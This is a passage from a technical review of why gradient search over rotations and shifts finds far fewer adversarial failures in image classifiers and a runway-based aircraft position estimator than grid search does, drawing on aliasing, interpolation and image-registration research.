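Across all nine combinations of dataset and training method in this test, spatial PGD missed between 84 and 93 per cent of the pictures for which grid search found an error. This is worse than in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, but here spatial PGD was at a disadvantage. All of these networks had been trained on examples it generated, so we would expect them to resist it. Engstrom and colleagues attacked standard networks without such training, so their results are better evidence that the search is weak in general.

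Yang and colleagues also checked whether 775 points were enough by testing networks trained with worst-of-10 on a finer grid, with 10 values for each shift and 75 for the angle, or 7,500 combinations. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points on SVHN, 1.3 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 to 2.3 points on CIFAR-100. The default grid therefore slightly overstates robustness, but this error is small compared with the gaps of 20 points or more between spatial PGD and the grid on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the table above.

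Spatial PGD worked surprisingly well for training, but only under certain conditions. Yang and colleagues took five steps from a random start for each training picture. In some runs they also added a penalty for giving different outputs to a picture and its transformed version. The KL penalty compares the predicted probabilities, and the ALP penalty compares the raw scores. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under the 775-point grid for each way of choosing the training transformations.

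| Training | One random transformation | Worst-of-10 | Worst-of-20 | Spatial PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 58.29% | 71.17% | – | 69.74% |
| ALP penalty | 71.97% | 75.89% | 76.72% | 77.72% |
| KL penalty | 73.50% | 77.34% | 77.52% | 78.89% |

Without a penalty, spatial PGD did slightly worse than worst-of-10, with a gap of about three points on SVHN. With a penalty, it did better on CIFAR-10 than even worst-of-20, which took about as long to run. The version Yang and colleagues published at NeurIPS has slightly different CIFAR-10 figures but the same ranking. Spatial PGD's advantage is only one or two points, and the penalty itself accounts for more of the improvement. With the KL penalty, even a single random transformation gave better results than worst-of-10 without a penalty. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using test-set accuracy, which gave the penalised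 networks some advantage.

Gradient search is poor at finding failures but can still produce good training examples. An attacker has to find one bad region for one picture on a fixed network, and that region may be 20° away from where the search starts. In training, Yang and colleagues used steps of 0.3° for the angle and 0.03 pixels for each shift. Even at full length, the five steps move the search at most 1.5° and 0.15 pixels per direction from its random start, which is hardly enough to find a distant failure.

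Training doesn't depend on any single search in this way. Yang and colleagues ran 80,000 training steps with 64 pictures per step. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so they used each one about 100 times, with a new random start each time. The gradient steps moved each example towards higher loss nearby, and the penalty trained the network to give the same output there as for the original. If outputs are stable around 100 scattered starting points, a failure anywhere in the range is unlikely. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that spatial PGD performed best only when they added a penalty for unstable outputs.

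The results also qualify the conjecture that a better search would improve training. Doubling the number of random tries from 10 to 20 raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one point with either penalty. Grid accuracy is a fair measure here because the grid evaluation does not depend on which search supplied the training examples.

### Estimating an aircraft's position

Theau and Ducoffe studied attacks on an estimate of an aircraft's position rather than on a classifier's label. Their software helps an aircraft land when satellite navigation or the airport's landing signal is unavailable. A neural network called YOLOv8-Pose finds the runway in a camera image and marks its four corners. A geometric procedure, the Perspective-n-Point solver, then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners' positions in the image and their known positions on the ground. The attacker may roll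 the camera image by up to a set angle. A roll about the camera's axis does not move the aircraft, so the correct position stays the same.

The attacks try to maximise the distance in metres between the estimated and true positions. Theau and Ducoffe count an error above 1,000 metres as a failure, which is a generous limit because the median error without any attack was 201 metres on 1,000 test images. If the network misses the runway or finds fewer than four corners, they set the error to 5,000 metres. The "survival rate" is the share of images whose error stays within 1,000 metres, and corresponds to a classifier's accuracy under attack.

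The experiment compared three searches on 100 randomly chosen images. Auto-PGD, adapted to work on the roll angle, followed the gradient of the position error. The other two were random search and GeoRobust, a gradient-free method that repeatedly divides the range of angles. The roll limits ranged from 2°, typical of light turbulence, to 30°, which airliners rarely exceed.

Auto-PGD did no better than random search, and GeoRobust produced the lowest survival rate at every limit. The attacker had only one angle to choose, so 61 evaluations would cover −30° to 30° in one-degree steps. When Theau and Ducoffe let the attacker change the contrast as well, Auto-PGD did worse than random search. With rolls of up to 10° and moderate changes in contrast, Auto-PGD's median error levelled off at about 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds.

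They also measured how much roll makes the software fail on 90 per cent of images. Within 2,600 metres of the runway, GeoRobust needed about 15°, and farther out about 30°. At most distances, Auto-PGD did not achieve this failure rate even at the experiment's limit of 45°. An engineer who had only the gradient results might conclude that the software tolerates any roll an airliner is likely to make.

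This study is a more independent test than that of Yang and colleagues, because it uses a different task, a different gradient attack and mirrored instead of black corners. But its pipeline poses difficulties for a gradient search that an image classifier does not. The software keeps only the runway detection with the highest confidence, so the estimated position can jump when a different detection becomes the most confident. The error also jumps to 5,000 metres when the corners disappear. A gradient measured on one side of a jump gives no information about the other side.

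The standard solver can't pass gradients back, so Theau and Ducoffe replaced it with a differentiable version, BPnP, for the gradient attack. On the network's predicted corners, the two solvers had similar median errors, at 201 and 238 metres, and they conclude that the replacement did not cause Auto-PGD's poor results. But the medians describe ordinary images. When the predicted corners were far off, BPnP became erratic, and its mean error rose to 58.6 per cent of the true distance. An attacker is looking for those cases, so the replacement may explain some of the gap.

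### Was the gradient attack badly tuned?

A weak result for one gradient attack could be due to bad settings. Yang and colleagues say that their steps of 0.3° and 0.03 pixels follow the settings of Engstrom and colleagues. If each step had its full length, 200 steps were enough to cross the whole allowed range, since they would cover 60° and 6 pixels.

How far each step moves the angle depends on whether the attack uses only the sign of the slope, as PGD does on pixels under an ℓ∞ cap. Suppose the loss rises by 0.01 per degree and the step size is 0.3. A signed step changes the angle by 0.3°. If the attack multiplies the slope by the step size instead, each step changes the angle by 0.003°, and 200 steps cover at most 0.6°. Engstrom and colleagues write only that they step in the direction of the gradient. The documentation of their published CIFAR-10 code, MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations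 and translations for CIFAR10*, lists only random search and grid search as spatial attacks, so it doesn't show which kind of step they used.

There are signs that the settings were poor, but they are at most part of the problem. Spatial PGD starts from a random transformation, so an attacker who keeps the most damaging transformation found during the search should do at least as well as a single random draw. On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, spatial PGD had no real advantage over a random draw. Either the search barely moved, or it moved without increasing the loss and abandoned more damaging transformations along the way. On the CIFAR-10 network trained on pixel-norm examples, the same settings reduced accuracy to 33.24 per cent, compared with 58.33 per cent for a single random transformation, so the search can evidently increase the loss when the loss surface is favourable.

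Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, addresses some of these objections, but it did no better than random search in Theau and Ducoffe's experiments. They do not report the number of steps or restarts, and the jumps in their pipeline make it hard to apply the result directly to classifiers.

Engstrom and colleagues describe a random start but mention no restarts, which are the most obvious missing test. Ten restarts would certainly help, because an attacker who kept the most damaging transformation tried, including the starting points, would already have the worst-of-10 result before taking any gradient steps. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the random starts alone would lower accuracy from 62.69 to about 20 per cent.

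A fair test would give each method the same amount of computation. For example, ten random starts with 38 gradient steps each take about 760 passes, counting forward and backward passes separately, which is close to the grid's 775. None of the three studies reports this comparison. It would show whether the gradient adds anything to random sampling, and a well-tuned gradient search might come much closer to the grid than the published figures suggest.

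The 2017 workshop paper described a plan to try more powerful first-order attacks to study the gap. The longer paper reports only one first-order attack, with the same 200 steps. It also mentions another first-order method, published by Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard in 2018, but says it is unclear how close that method comes to an exhaustive search. The experiments are therefore convincing evidence that spatial PGD, as researchers have normally run it, is a poor measure of robustness to rotations and shifts, but weaker evidence that every gradient attack must fail.

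### Vision transformers and vision-language models

All three studies used convolutional networks. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and compare the patches with one another, or vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together. The studies don't show whether gradient search fails on these systems too.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measures the accuracy of six models, including versions of the widely used ViT and Swin, under the most damaging shifts. It tests shifts that move part of the picture out of view and shifts of a sixth of a pixel or more. The paper's own design, which aims to make the output independent of small shifts, was the most robust in both tests. The tests do not compare gradient search with grid search, so they neither confirm nor rule out the reasonable suspicion that spatial PGD fails on vision transformers and vision-language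 models. A grid search would be easy to run on either, since it needs only the model's outputs.

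## Why the loss is hard to climb in angle and shift

A gradient search over angle and shift often stops at a low nearby peak of the loss and misses the misclassified transformations, which lie elsewhere. Published plots show many such peaks. It is less certain why they exist, and why they stop a search over three parameters when a search over thousands of pixels usually gets past them.

### A loss curve with two peaks

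Suppose an attacker may only rotate one picture, by an angle θ between −30° and 30°, and the loss follows this invented curve:

L(θ) = 0.1 + 0.5 · exp(−((θ + 10)/6)²) + 2.4 · exp(−((θ − 21)/3)²)

The curve has a broad, low peak at −10°, where the loss is 0.6, and a narrow, high peak at 21°, where it is 2.5. If only two labels are plausible, the classifier is wrong when the correct label's probability is below one half, which means a loss above 0.69. This happens only between about 17.5° and 24.5°.

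At 0° the slope is −0.017 per degree, so a search that starts there moves towards negative angles. It stops at −10°, where the slope is zero and the label is still correct. At 16° the slope is +0.166 per degree, and a search from there climbs to 21° and succeeds. The lowest point between the two peaks is at about 10°. Every start below it leads to the wrong peak, so a single search from a random angle succeeds one time in three. Ten random guesses with no gradient steps succeed 72 per cent of the time, and a grid with a point every 2° always succeeds, because it includes 18°, 20°, 22° and 24°. Ten gradient searches from random starts would succeed 98 per cent of the time, but each might take dozens of steps.

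A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph. Any peak that gradient ascent reaches on a concave function is the highest. This curve is not concave, because the line between its two peaks has a height of about 1.8 at 10°, where the loss is only 0.1.

### Peaks, flat regions and scattered failures

Engstrom and colleagues attribute the failure of spatial PGD to low peaks in the loss. These peaks appear in their plots of the actual loss as the angle and horizontal shift vary together, made for a few random images from each dataset. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks than the others, but they also had flat regions where a gradient search makes no progress.

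The flat regions may come from the network's confidence. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to any score is at most 1 − p, where p is the correct label's probability. At p = 0.9999, a given change in the scores therefore moves the loss about 5,000 times less than at p = 0.5. The MNIST network is right on more than 99 per cent of the original pictures, so it is probably very confident on many of them.

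Engstrom and colleagues also marked the angles at which the network was wrong for 50 random ImageNet pictures. A picture could fail in several separate ranges of angles, with correct labels in between. CIFAR-10 and MNIST pictures showed the same pattern. Over the whole grid of angles and shifts, most pictures failed at a small number of points, but a significant minority failed at a fifth or more of them.

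If the attacker maximizes the lead of the best wrong label over the correct one, each separate interval of failure has its own peak, because that lead is positive inside the intervals and negative between them. Cross-entropy usually has separate peaks too, but it doesn't have to, because it can stay high between the intervals if the correct label is only narrowly ahead of several others.

Training affects how scattered the failures are. Yang and colleagues plotted the angles at which several networks failed on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The pattern was more fragmented for networks trained on a mixture of original and transformed images than for those trained on transformed images alone. Adding a penalty for unstable outputs to the mixed training made the pattern less fragmented.

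There is less evidence about the heights of the peaks for angles and shifts than for pixel changes. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack on pixels many times, but Engstrom and colleagues report no comparable experiment for angles and shifts. They describe the peaks as low based on a handful of plotted surfaces. The data on failing angles cover more pictures but show only whether the label was wrong.

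### Few directions to choose from

Engstrom and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the small number of parameters makes non-concavity a crucial obstacle. Two arguments favour this interpretation.

With three parameters, a step along the gradient raises the loss at most about 1.7 times as fast as a typical random step, so random steps are a serious alternative. Suppose the attacker scales the three parameters to have equal ranges and takes small steps of equal length. A quarter of all random directions then raise the loss at least half as fast as the gradient direction, and the best of ten raises it 82 per cent as fast on average. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, the best of ten random directions raises it only about 3 per cent as fast.

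The other argument is that a search over fewer parameters has fewer directions in which to escape. A search is stuck at a point only if the loss falls in every direction it can take. As a crude model, take a point where the slope is zero, and suppose the loss is equally likely to curve up or down along each of n perpendicular directions, independently of the others. The probability that it curves down along all of them is 1/2ⁿ, which is one in eight for three parameters and about 1 in 10^925 for 3,072 pixel values. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real curvatures are not independent and the cap on pixel changes can also stop a search. But the model shows how a search that can only rotate and shift the image can get stuck at a point where a small change to the pixels would raise the loss further.

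Low dimension can only partly explain why the loss is hard to climb. If the loss rose steadily to a single peak, gradient ascent would find that peak even with only one or three parameters. Something must also make the loss rise and fall several times within the allowed range.

### How far a small shift moves a picture

One possible reason is that a modest rotation or shift changes the pixels a great deal. If a colour picture of CIFAR-10 size shows a white square ten pixels wide on a black background, moving the square one pixel to the right changes 20 pixels, or 60 entries across the three colour channels, by the full brightness range of 0 to 1. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is √60, or about 7.7. Changing all 3,072 entries by the usual cap of 8/255 produces a distance of only about 1.7.

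Even a single step of spatial PGD is large on this scale. With bilinear interpolation, one of Yang and colleagues' 0.03-pixel steps can change a pixel at a black-and-white edge by 7.7 brightness levels out of 255, nearly the cap of 8. One of their 0.3° steps moves a point 16 pixels from the centre by 0.08 pixels, which can change its brightness by 21 levels. A 30° rotation moves the same point more than 8 pixels.

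An attacker who has to move the image by several pixels to reach a failure will probably soon leave the region where the loss is roughly linear. Outside that region, the slope at the start is a poor guide to the loss. This is an inference from the distances involved, as none of the studies described here measured how far the linear approximation holds along a rotation.

### Edges and the path through pixel space

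Distance matters more because the picture follows a bent path through pixel space. When the white square moves one pixel to the right, one column of pixels turns white and another turns black. Moving it a second pixel changes the column to the right of each. The two changes share no pixels, so they are at right angles in pixel space. A derivative taken at the start covers only the columns that change first.

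In *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005) studied this bending for idealised pictures without pixels. They treated each picture as a point in a very high-dimensional space, where all the shifted and rotated versions of an object form a curve or surface they called an image appearance manifold. If the picture has sharp edges, the manifold has no derivative anywhere.

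A square with sides of length 1 shows why. When it moves sideways by a small amount h, the area that changes colour is 2h, and the distance between the two pictures is the square root of that area:

distance = √(2h)

Reducing the shift from 0.01 to 0.0001, a factor of a hundred, reduces the distance only from 0.14 to 0.014, a factor of ten. For a shift h, the distance divided by the shift is √(2/h), which grows without limit as h approaches zero, so the distance has no finite slope at zero shift.

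Blurring the picture removes its sharp edges and makes the surface smooth, but the surface's direction then depends on the amount of blur. For a moving disc, Wakin and colleagues calculated that halving a small blur turns the direction by about 26.6°, so it never settles as the blur shrinks. They also found that the surface turns abruptly where part of an object disappears. When a square starts to slide out of the frame, for example, the direction changes by 45°, even after blurring. The rotations and shifts in the attack experiments also push parts of the picture out of the frame, so their paths may contain similar abrupt turns.

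Real images are made of pixels, which limits what this result proves about attacks. The path twists only down to the scale of the pixel grid, so spatial PGD does have gradients to follow, except at kinks introduced by interpolation. But each gradient describes the loss only for shifts of less than about a pixel, while the allowed range spans 6 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 48 on ImageNet. Edges in photographs are often softer than those in a drawing of a square, which should make the path bend more gently.

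Wakin and colleagues studied image registration, the task of finding the position or angle that makes one picture match another. They conclude that Newton's method, which uses first and second derivatives, will not work in general on sharp pictures. A coarse-to-fine version works. It blurs both pictures heavily, takes a step, and repeats with less blur. In one test, the first guess for a disc's position was off by about 39 pixels in one direction and 49 in the other. Four steps reduced both errors to less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel.

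This is evidence that low dimension alone doesn't make the loss hard to climb, since the search had only two parameters and still crossed dozens of pixels. But registration has a simple objective, the difference between two pictures, and blurring turns it into one broad valley. A classifier's loss may have peaks of its own, and the network's output on a blurred picture may have little to do with its output on the sharp one, so the coarse-to-fine method may not work for attacks.

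### Networks that react to single-pixel shifts

The network's response might change abruptly even if the picture changed smoothly. Most convolutional networks reduce the resolution of their internal representations several times, for example by keeping only every second value. According to signal-processing theory, the representation must be blurred before this step, or fine detail turns into false coarse patterns, which is called aliasing.

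*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example with max-pooling. Here, max-pooling divides a sequence into pairs and keeps the larger value of each. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, but the same sequence shifted by one place becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. With blurring before values are discarded, the original sequence gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted one gives 0.75 throughout, so the two outputs differ much less.

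Each further reduction makes the problem worse. After one halving, a network layer responds consistently only to shifts by an even number of pixels. After five halvings, as in the network Zhang examined, exact consistency requires shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured the effect of small shifts on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and six networks. They shrank each picture, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. This changed the predicted label for 11 to 29 per cent of pictures on the five networks in their comparison of software packages. When they cropped the pictures as in ordinary training, a one-pixel shift changed the label for 5 to 14 per cent. They did not search for a damaging shift, so these figures describe an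 arbitrary small movement. Classifiers they trained on early layers changed their answer less than 5 per cent of the time, and the rate rose with depth, as expected if repeated subsampling were responsible.

Both papers also plot the correct label's probability as the object moves. For the selected pictures, the probability jumps up and down within shifts of a few pixels, so the loss must too. These plots are the most direct evidence of a mechanism that could produce spurious local maxima, at least for shifts.

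Azulay and Weiss also trained a small network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. It was completely insensitive to translation and about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling, but they did not consider the approach feasible for larger images. Blurring takes less computation but is only partly effective. With Zhang's blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the label for about 15 per cent of the pictures on black backgrounds, because the operations after the blur can bring back fine detail. In one of Azulay and Weiss's examples, a shift turns the blurred and subsampled values 0, 4, 4, 0 into 1, 6, 1, 0. Both sets add up to 8, but a unit that responds only to values above 5 would respond only to the second.

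Later designs go further. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) replaces fixed subsampling with a rule that chooses which positions to keep based on their values. This gives exact invariance to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture return on the other. *Alias-Free ViT* also handles shifts by fractions of a pixel. It filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, temporarily raises the resolution around non-linear operations, and uses a form of attention whose output shifts with its input.

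The larger of its two models gives the clearest test of how much damage aliasing does:

| Model | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy under the worst cyclic shift on a half-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 82.0% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive subsampling | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free design | 81.8% | 81.1% |

The original design loses 10.7 points under cyclic shifts and the alias-free one loses 0.7, so aliasing and related departures from shift-invariance account for nearly all of the drop. Realistic shifts are harder to withstand because new content enters at one side. Shifman and Weiss (2024) found in *Lost in Translation* that a realistic one-pixel shift could still fool models designed to withstand cyclic shifts 11 per cent of the time. In newer general-purpose vision models, such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, a one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about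 40 per cent of test pictures.

Aliasing is therefore a well-tested cause of errors under small shifts, but a less certain cause of the failure of gradient search. None of these experiments tests spatial PGD on a network before and after removing the aliasing. They also focus on shifts, while rotations reduce accuracy more in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues. A rotation moves each small part of the picture almost as a shift would, so aliasing probably contributes there too, although removing it does not make a network recognise a tilted object.

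### A separate displacement for every pixel

Gradients work very well for some attacks that bend a picture instead of rotating or shifting all of it. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) give every pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement, for a total of 2,048 parameters in a CIFAR-10 picture. They compute the new pixel values with the same bilinear interpolation that spatial PGD uses. They then minimise the sum of two terms, one that is high until the network gives a chosen wrong label and one that is high when neighbouring pixels move differently. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, uses successive gradients to estimate how the slope is changing.

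The attack produced the chosen label in at least 99.9 per cent of cases on three MNIST networks, and in 99.56 and 98.84 per cent on two CIFAR-10 networks. The largest displacements were mostly near the edges of objects. When people compared deformed and original ImageNet-style pictures, they picked the deformed one as more realistic 47 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

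Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, reached similar success rates with a simpler first-order method. Let f be a wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, which is negative as long as the classifier is right. ADef calculates how f would change if each pixel moved slightly, and collects these rates in a field D with two numbers per pixel. If f were linear, the smallest displacement field that brings it to zero, in the least-squares sense, would be

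τ = −f · D / Σ|D|².

ADef applies this deformation and repeats the calculation until the label changes. On two ImageNet networks, it succeeded on about 99 per cent or more of the correctly classified pictures, in an average of just over four steps. The largest pixel movement averaged only about 0.6 pixels, but the largest brightness change averaged about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times a cap of 8/255. On MNIST, the largest brightness change averaged about 0.75.

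These attacks face most of the same obstacles as spatial PGD: sharp edges in the images, the same interpolation, subsampling in the networks, and large changes in some pixels. Gradients still succeed here, so these obstacles alone cannot be enough to make a gradient search fail.

### Is the obstacle dimension or geometry?

The number of parameters is the most obvious difference between the two kinds of attack, and it also affects how far an attacker has to move. To a first approximation, moving pixel i by τᵢ changes the loss by

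gᵢ · (∇xᵢ · τᵢ),

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel's brightness and ∇xᵢ is the rate at which the picture's brightness changes from place to place. If every pixel can move separately, the attacker chooses each direction so that all the terms are positive. In a whole-picture shift, all pixels must move in the same direction, so some terms are positive and others negative, and they largely cancel. For d terms of equal size with random signs, separate movement has √d times the effect, or about 300 times for a picture 299 pixels square. Real terms are unequal and neighbouring pixels are related, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

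This would explain why ADef needs displacements of only about half a pixel, while an attacker who shifts the whole picture must move it much farther, if a shift works at all. On the standard ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues, a grid of shifts up to 24 pixels in each direction reduced accuracy only from 75.96 to 60.42 per cent. The grid points were 12 pixels apart, so a finer grid would find more failures, but the contrast with ADef is still large. Low dimension and long distance may therefore be parts of one explanation. With few parameters, the first-order effects cancel, so the attacker must move the image farther, to where the initial slope no longer applies.

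Alaifari and colleagues ran an experiment that partly tests this idea. They smoothed the displacement field with a Gaussian filter, which forces nearby pixels to move together, and counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels. These are the results for the Inception-v3 network on ImageNet:

| Filter width (pixels) | Success rate | Average largest displacement (pixels) | Average number of steps |
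|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.12% | 0.53 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 | 5.5 |

As the field becomes smoother, the attacker has fewer independent choices, needs larger displacements and succeeds less often. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the gradient search itself becomes worse. Perhaps fewer pictures have a smooth deformation of up to 3 pixels that fools the network. The experiment has no grid search to distinguish these possibilities. Even the smoothest fields also leave the attacker far more choices than the three in an angle and two shifts. With a filter width of 8, points 30 pixels apart can still move almost independently, which allows roughly 200 independent numbers.

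The kind of deformation also differs. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that attacks like that of Xiao and colleagues tend to rearrange pixels within small regions rather than produce a global change based on an object's shape, whatever weight the attacker puts on smoothness. In effect, these attacks use displacement to alter individual pixel values, so they may succeed for the same reasons as PGD on pixels. A classifier's weakness to such local rearrangements may have little in common with its weakness to a 25° tilt.

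The comparison therefore suggests that the number of parameters, more than sharp edges or interpolation, is the main reason gradients fail, but too many things change at once to be sure. A cleaner experiment would keep three parameters but replace rotation and translation with three fixed noise patterns. The attacker would choose only how strongly to add each pattern, using either PGD or a grid search over the three strengths. If PGD matched the grid, having only three parameters would not be the obstacle, and the long, curved path an image follows through pixel space as it rotates would be the more likely cause. A second experiment could keep rotations and shifts but run spatial PGD on an alias-free network, to test whether a smoother response makes the network's remaining failures easier to find.

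## How interpolation between pixels shapes the loss and its gradient

Bilinear interpolation gives spatial PGD a gradient, but at each point in the image that gradient depends on only four neighbouring pixels. Interpolation also blurs the image by an amount that varies with the shift, which can create a small peak in the loss at each half-pixel offset. These peaks can stop a search over translations but matter much less for rotations, so interpolation probably contributes to the failure of gradient search without being its main cause.

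### The bilinear formula and its slope

Let (x, y) be the point in the original that corresponds to one pixel of the transformed picture, where x counts columns and y counts rows. With Uₙₘ for the brightness of the original in row n and column m, Jaderberg and colleagues compute the new brightness as

V = Σₙ Σₘ Uₙₘ · max(0, 1 − |x − m|) · max(0, 1 − |y − n|).

The first max is zero for any column a full pixel or more from x, and the second does the same for rows, so only the four surrounding pixels count. Call them U₁ (upper left), U₂ (upper right), U₃ (lower left) and U₄ (lower right). If the point lies a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down, the sum is

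V = (1 − a)(1 − b)·U₁ + a(1 − b)·U₂ + (1 − a)b·U₃ + ab·U₄,

and its slope as the point moves to the right is

∂V/∂x = (1 − b)(U₂ − U₁) + b(U₄ − U₃).

This slope contains only differences between adjacent pixels. It does not depend on a, so it stays constant until the point reaches the next column, where it jumps to a new value. Suppose the upper row reads 40, 100, 90 and the lower row 60, 80, 30, and the point moves midway between them. The slope is 40 brightness levels per pixel between the first two columns and −30 between the next two. The brightness rises linearly to 90 at the second column and then falls linearly, so its curve has a corner there but no jump.

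A curve has no single slope at a corner, so Jaderberg and colleagues use sub-gradients, which assign a slope there by convention. When a point lies exactly on a column, their printed formula keeps a non-zero term only for the pixel in that column. The slope then equals that pixel's brightness, even in a uniform picture, where it should be zero. Common implementations avoid this by using the difference between that pixel and the one to its right. In the untransformed picture, every point lies on a column and a row, so a search that started there would start at a corner. Spatial PGD starts from a random transformation, which is almost never at a corner.

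To get the slope of the loss with respect to the angle or a shift, the attack multiplies three numbers for each pixel and adds up the products: the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel's value, the slope of the image's brightness at the sampling point, and the speed at which the sampling point moves. All points move at the same speed in a shift, but in a rotation the speed rises from zero at the centre to 0.28 pixels per degree at a distance of 16 pixels. A bright object two pixels from a sampling point does not affect the brightness slope there until the point moves next to it.

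### A bright pixel between two positions

Take a row of black pixels with one bright pixel of value 100, and shift it to the right by t, a number between 0 and 1. Bilinear interpolation spreads the brightness over two pixels, which get the values

100(1 − t) and 100t.

The brighter of the two pixels falls from 100 at t = 0 to 50 at t = 0.5, then climbs back to 100 at t = 1. If a network recognises the object by its brightest pixel, the loss is highest when that pixel is dimmest. For shifts between −3 and 3 pixels, the loss has six equal peaks, at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5. Gradient ascent from t = 0.2 moves to 0.5 and stays near it. With steps of 0.03 pixels, it overshoots slightly, then steps back because the slope has changed sign.

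The peaks here are equally high, so an attacker loses nothing by stopping at the nearest one. Stopping there matters when the loss also changes for another reason. Suppose the ripple raises and lowers the loss at a rate of 1 per pixel, and the loss also rises steadily by 0.3 per pixel towards a shift of 3 pixels. The total slope then alternates between 1.3 and −0.7. A search from t = 0.2 still stops at 0.5, although the loss is 0.6 higher at 2.5. If the steady rise were 1.2 per pixel, the slope would alternate between 2.2 and 0.2, and the search would climb past every ripple.

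Even a very low ripple can therefore stop a search if it is steeper than the rest of the loss. This could easily happen in the flat regions that Engstrom and colleagues plotted for MNIST, where a faint ripple may be the only slope the search can follow.

Photographs rarely contain isolated bright pixels, and larger details lose less contrast. If stripes repeat every p pixels, a half-pixel shift across them leaves a fraction cos(π/p) of their contrast. Stripes that repeat every 2 pixels become uniform grey, while those that repeat every 4 pixels keep 71 per cent of their contrast and those that repeat every 16 keep 98 per cent. The blur should therefore matter more in a CIFAR-10 picture, where an eye or a wheel may be 4 pixels wide, than in an ImageNet picture, where the same feature may be 40 pixels wide.

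### Why rotation weakens the ripples

In a horizontal shift, all sampling points reach the next column together, so the slopes of their pixel values change at the same time and their blur rises and falls together. In a rotation, the points reach the next row or column at different angles. A point 16 pixels to the right of the centre meets the next row after 3.6°, one 8 pixels out after 7.2°, and one 4 pixels out after 14.5°. Between −30° and 30°, the sampling points of a CIFAR-10 picture cross a row or column roughly 15,000 times in total. Each crossing changes the slope of one pixel's value, so the loss has very many small corners instead of the few large ones that a shift produces.

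Interpolation doesn't blur the image at 0°. After a few degrees of rotation, some sampling points lie near pixel centres and others midway between them, so the average blur hardly changes with further rotation. The average blur therefore has a single sharp dip at 0° and no regular ripples across the range of angles.

Rotation also weakens the ripples that shifts cause in the loss. When an image is rotated by 6°, two points 10 pixels apart in a row differ in height by about one pixel. The sampling points across an object of that width then fall at every position between two pixel rows, so a further half-pixel shift sharpens some parts of the object and blurs others. If spatial PGD draws its starting angle uniformly between −30° and 30°, 80% of its starts are rotated by more than 6° in either direction. A network that relies on a very small detail could still produce ripples at those angles,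 but one that relies on the whole object should produce few.

### Ripples in medical image registration

Researchers who align medical scans ran into the same problem in the 1990s. They often use mutual information, a score for how well the brightness at each place in one scan predicts the brightness in the other. Pluim, Maintz and Viergever (1999), in *Mutual information matching and interpolation artifacts*, found interpolation artefacts when aligning clinical images with two interpolation methods. *Interpolation artefacts in mutual information-based image registration* (2000) traces them to positions where the grids of the two scans line up. Fewer points need interpolation there, and the score changes suddenly. The resulting local peaks hinder the search and prevent alignment to within a fraction of a pixel. Resampling one scan slightly, so that the grids no longer match, can make the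 score much smoother.

A simpler score adds up the squared differences between the two pictures at each grid point. *On Removing Interpolation and Resampling Artifacts in Rigid Image Registration* (Aganj, Yeo and colleagues, 2013) shows that this score contains an error that repeats with every pixel of shift, because interpolation changes the sum of the squared brightness values. In the row with one bright pixel, that sum falls from 10,000 to 5,000 at a shift of half a pixel and returns to 10,000 at a full pixel.

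Aganj and colleagues reduced a brain scan from 129 to 13 pixels on each side and compared it with itself at shifts 0.1 pixels apart. The sum of squared differences at grid points had a separate bump for every pixel. When they instead integrated the squared difference over the whole interpolated picture, the bumps almost disappeared. The two scores still had nearly the same overall shape, and they correlated with the score from the full-resolution scan at 0.993 for the sum and 0.996 for the integral. The bumps can thus turn the gradient the wrong way while barely changing the overall shape of the score.

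They also rotated one image of random noise against another on a sphere. The score should have been roughly constant, but it oscillated with a period of 4.6°, about the spacing of the mesh points. The artefact was strongest where the two meshes lined up exactly, as one would expect from the calculation for flat images. Averaging over five times as many scattered points reduced the standard deviation of the score from 16.7 to 2.5.

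This remedy does not work for attacks on classifiers. In registration, the researcher chooses how to compute the score and can add more points. A classifier accepts only a fixed grid of pixels, so the blurred picture is its real input and the ripples are a real part of its loss. The attacker can't remove them from the loss but could try to keep them out of the gradient.

### Slopes from a wider neighbourhood

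*Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) replaces the four-pixel slope with one measured over a larger area. For each output pixel, the method uses bilinear interpolation to find the brightness at eight random points around it, typically about one output pixel away. It then fits a plane to these values by least squares and uses the plane's tilt as the slope. A bright pixel two columns away, which the bilinear slope ignores, can now affect the slope.

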